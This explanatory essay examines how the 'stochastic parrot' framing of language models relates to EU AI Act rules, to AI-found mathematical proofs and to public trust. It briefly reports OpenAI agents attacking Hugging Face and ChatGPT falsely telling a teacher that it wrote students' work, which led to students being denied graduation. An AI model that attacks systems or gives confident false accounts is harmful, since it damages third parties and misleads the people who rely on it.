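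The clearest link between the description and a remedy is in Kemp (2025), *What if generative AI is reaching its limits?*, published by the European Parliament's research service. Kemp explained that generative AI maps statistical relationships in its training data and so mistakes noise for meaningful patterns. He wrote that larger models did not appear to solve this, so the EU should put more money into alternatives, such as systems that combine pattern-matching with explicit rules of logic. He noted that the EU's 700-million-euro GenAI4EU programme mostly funds applications of generative AI. The 2021 paper had also called for research beyond ever larger models, but Kemp made his case without mentioning parrots or autocomplete.

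No statute or regulation in the United States, Britain or the EU appears to contain the phrase "stochastic parrot". No one appears to have counted how often witnesses and lawmakers use that phrase or "autocomplete" in hearings.

### Did the parrot lead to Europe's training-data summaries?

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. This duty looks as though it came from "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots," which called for documented training data three years before legislators adopted the Act.

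The legislative record points to copyright instead. Generative AI hardly featured in the European Commission's 2021 proposal, which used the word "chatbot" once in 108 pages, according to The Japan Times (2023). By April 2023, after ChatGPT's release, members of the European Parliament were rushing to add rules. The text they adopted that June required a summary only of training data "protected under copyright law". Negotiators later widened the duty to cover all training content, but the Act's preamble still says the summary should help people with legitimate interests, "including copyright holders", to enforce their rights.

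The Act's exceptions also suggest that bias was not legislators' main concern. Developers of most open-source models do not have to prepare the technical documentation, but they must still publish the summary and have a policy for complying with copyright law. A law aimed mainly at bias would probably require the summary to explain why developers chose their sources and whom those sources leave out.

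Other parts of the Act are closer to the paper, as the table shows.

| Remedy in the 2021 paper | Does it depend on models lacking meaning? | Nearest duty in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Curate and document training data | No | Public summary; fuller documentation, including checks for bias, for authorities that ask |
| Weigh energy and money before building | No | State the model's energy use in the documentation |
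| Ask whether to build the model | Partly | None; developers need not justify building a model |
| Consider watermarks on synthetic text | Largely, because readers may take it for a person's words | Mark synthetic output so that software can detect it |

Even here the paper's influence is uncertain. The Commission's 2021 proposal, published only a month after the paper, already required high-risk systems to use well-governed data. Gebru and others had been promoting standard data sheets for datasets since 2018, so the idea of documentation predates the paper. Brando's briefing came a year after the Act, too late to have shaped it.

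The two purposes also require different information. A novelist wants to know whether a developer used her book, while someone studying bias wants to know which groups wrote the text, what the filters removed and why. A list of the largest sources would help the novelist a little if it included her publisher's website, but it would hardly help the researcher.

### What a proof of the Riemann hypothesis can settle

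Bender and Alexander Koller had set out the argument about meaning in 2020, with a story about an octopus. The octopus taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands and learns the patterns in their messages well enough to pose as one of them. But it has never seen anything they write about, so when the other person is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it can't give a useful answer.

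Chatbots now handle such questions easily. Critics of the parrot description conclude that enough text must carry much information about the world. A defender can reply that the chatbot has still never met a bear, and that words can be useful without referring to anything. The two sides are partly answering different questions, one about what a system can do and the other about how its words relate to the world.

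Mathematics now provides the strongest evidence about performance. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

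These results refute the low-capability version of the claim. Nobody had written a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for Claude to copy, and haphazardly stitching text together does not produce one. Bender and colleagues had also pointed to studies in which models passed language tests by exploiting accidental clues in the questions. That explanation fails here because Lean rejects any step that does not follow. Describing Claude as recombining familiar symbols would not identify anything a model cannot do, since every mathematician does the same.

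The proof does not settle the claim about meaning. Lean checks whether symbols follow the rules, and nobody thinks it understands prime numbers. Mathematics is also a poor test of reference, since philosophers disagree about whether mathematical words refer to anything. A better objection to the 2021 argument is that training has changed. Its premise was that models learn only from the form of text, but developers now also reward them when a program runs or a proof passes a check, and many models learn from images too. A legislature doesn't need to decide whether any of this amounts to understanding, which depends on what one means by the word.

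In a footnote, Bender and colleagues suggested a more practical test, which is whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of the system's output. This seems wrong as a test of meaning, since a person can mean what she says without being accountable to anyone. But it is a good question for a regulator, and the answer does not depend on any theorem.

The proof also partly supports Kemp. A generative model found it, but a system of explicit logical rules verified it, which is close to the combination he wanted the EU to fund. His suggestion that generative AI might be reaching its limits now looks less plausible.

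### Too little concern and too much trust

A policymaker who takes "parrot" to mean "not very capable" may dismiss risks that come from high capability. Bender told Congress that talk of malevolent thinking machines was "a deflection and a distraction", and McQuillan complained that British policy prioritized the "fake dangers" of rogue AI. A year after Bender's testimony, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, described the opposite problem to a Senate subcommittee. She said that policy discussions often treat human-level AI as "either science fiction or marketing", although several leading companies were seriously trying to build it (Tech Policy Press transcript).

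The inference from "no understanding" to "no serious danger" is weak. A computer executes code according to its form, so a program that breaks into a server does the same damage whether or not its author understood what a server is. When hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company's defenders had no reason to care whether the agents meant anything. The parrot argument therefore doesn't show that language models' hacking ability is limited, and hacking is one of the fields where capability is most dangerous.

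One reason Bender gave for her position was that stories about rogue machines blame the technology for what people choose to do. That objection does not depend on models being weak. California's attorney general, whose case against OpenAI treats the models as dangerous, raised it too. The 2021 paper also took models' fluency seriously, warning that extremists could use it to make a recruitment forum look busy.

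There is no direct evidence that the phrase has made legislators complacent. Toner did not blame it, and scepticism about AI has many other sources. Some legislators are plainly not complacent. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, one peer urged the government to protect humanity from risks "including extinction" and feared that it had only about five years to act.

People who thought AI had limited capabilities and people who thought it was highly capable wanted some of the same laws. Bender, in the first camp, asked the House for transparency and accountability. Toner, in the second, later asked the Senate for transparency, independent audits, whistleblower protection and clearer liability. They differed over what companies should reveal. Bender wanted information about training data, while Toner wanted better ways to measure dangerous abilities.

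People who think of a model as a knowledgeable being can make the reverse mistake. *Assistant, Parrot, or Colonizing Loudspeaker?* (Gupta, Atef and colleagues, 2024) describes a teacher in Texas who pasted students' work into ChatGPT in 2023 and asked whether it had written the text. ChatGPT wrongly said yes, as it did even for passages from *Crime and Punishment*, and several students were denied graduation. The chatbot had no record of its past output. A teacher who thought of it as a parrot would probably not have asked, although nobody knows whether this teacher had heard the phrase "stochastic parrot".

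Institutions can also trust a developer's description too readily. The Irish civil liberties group ICCL complains in *How not to deploy generative AI* that the European Parliament's archive treated Anthropic's account of the principles behind Claude as "gospel truth", without an independent evaluation. But praise does not always increase trust. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which people were less willing to adopt a chatbot when its description suggested greater competence.

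The mathematical results could encourage misplaced trust if people credit the model with reliability that came from the checking. Suppose each of the 17 million lines had an independent chance of only one in a million of being wrong. The probability that the whole proof was correct would be

(1 − 1/1,000,000)¹⁷'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00000004

or about one in 24 million. Readers can trust the proof because Lean checked every line. No comparable program can check a chatbot's story about a senator's campaign in 1987.
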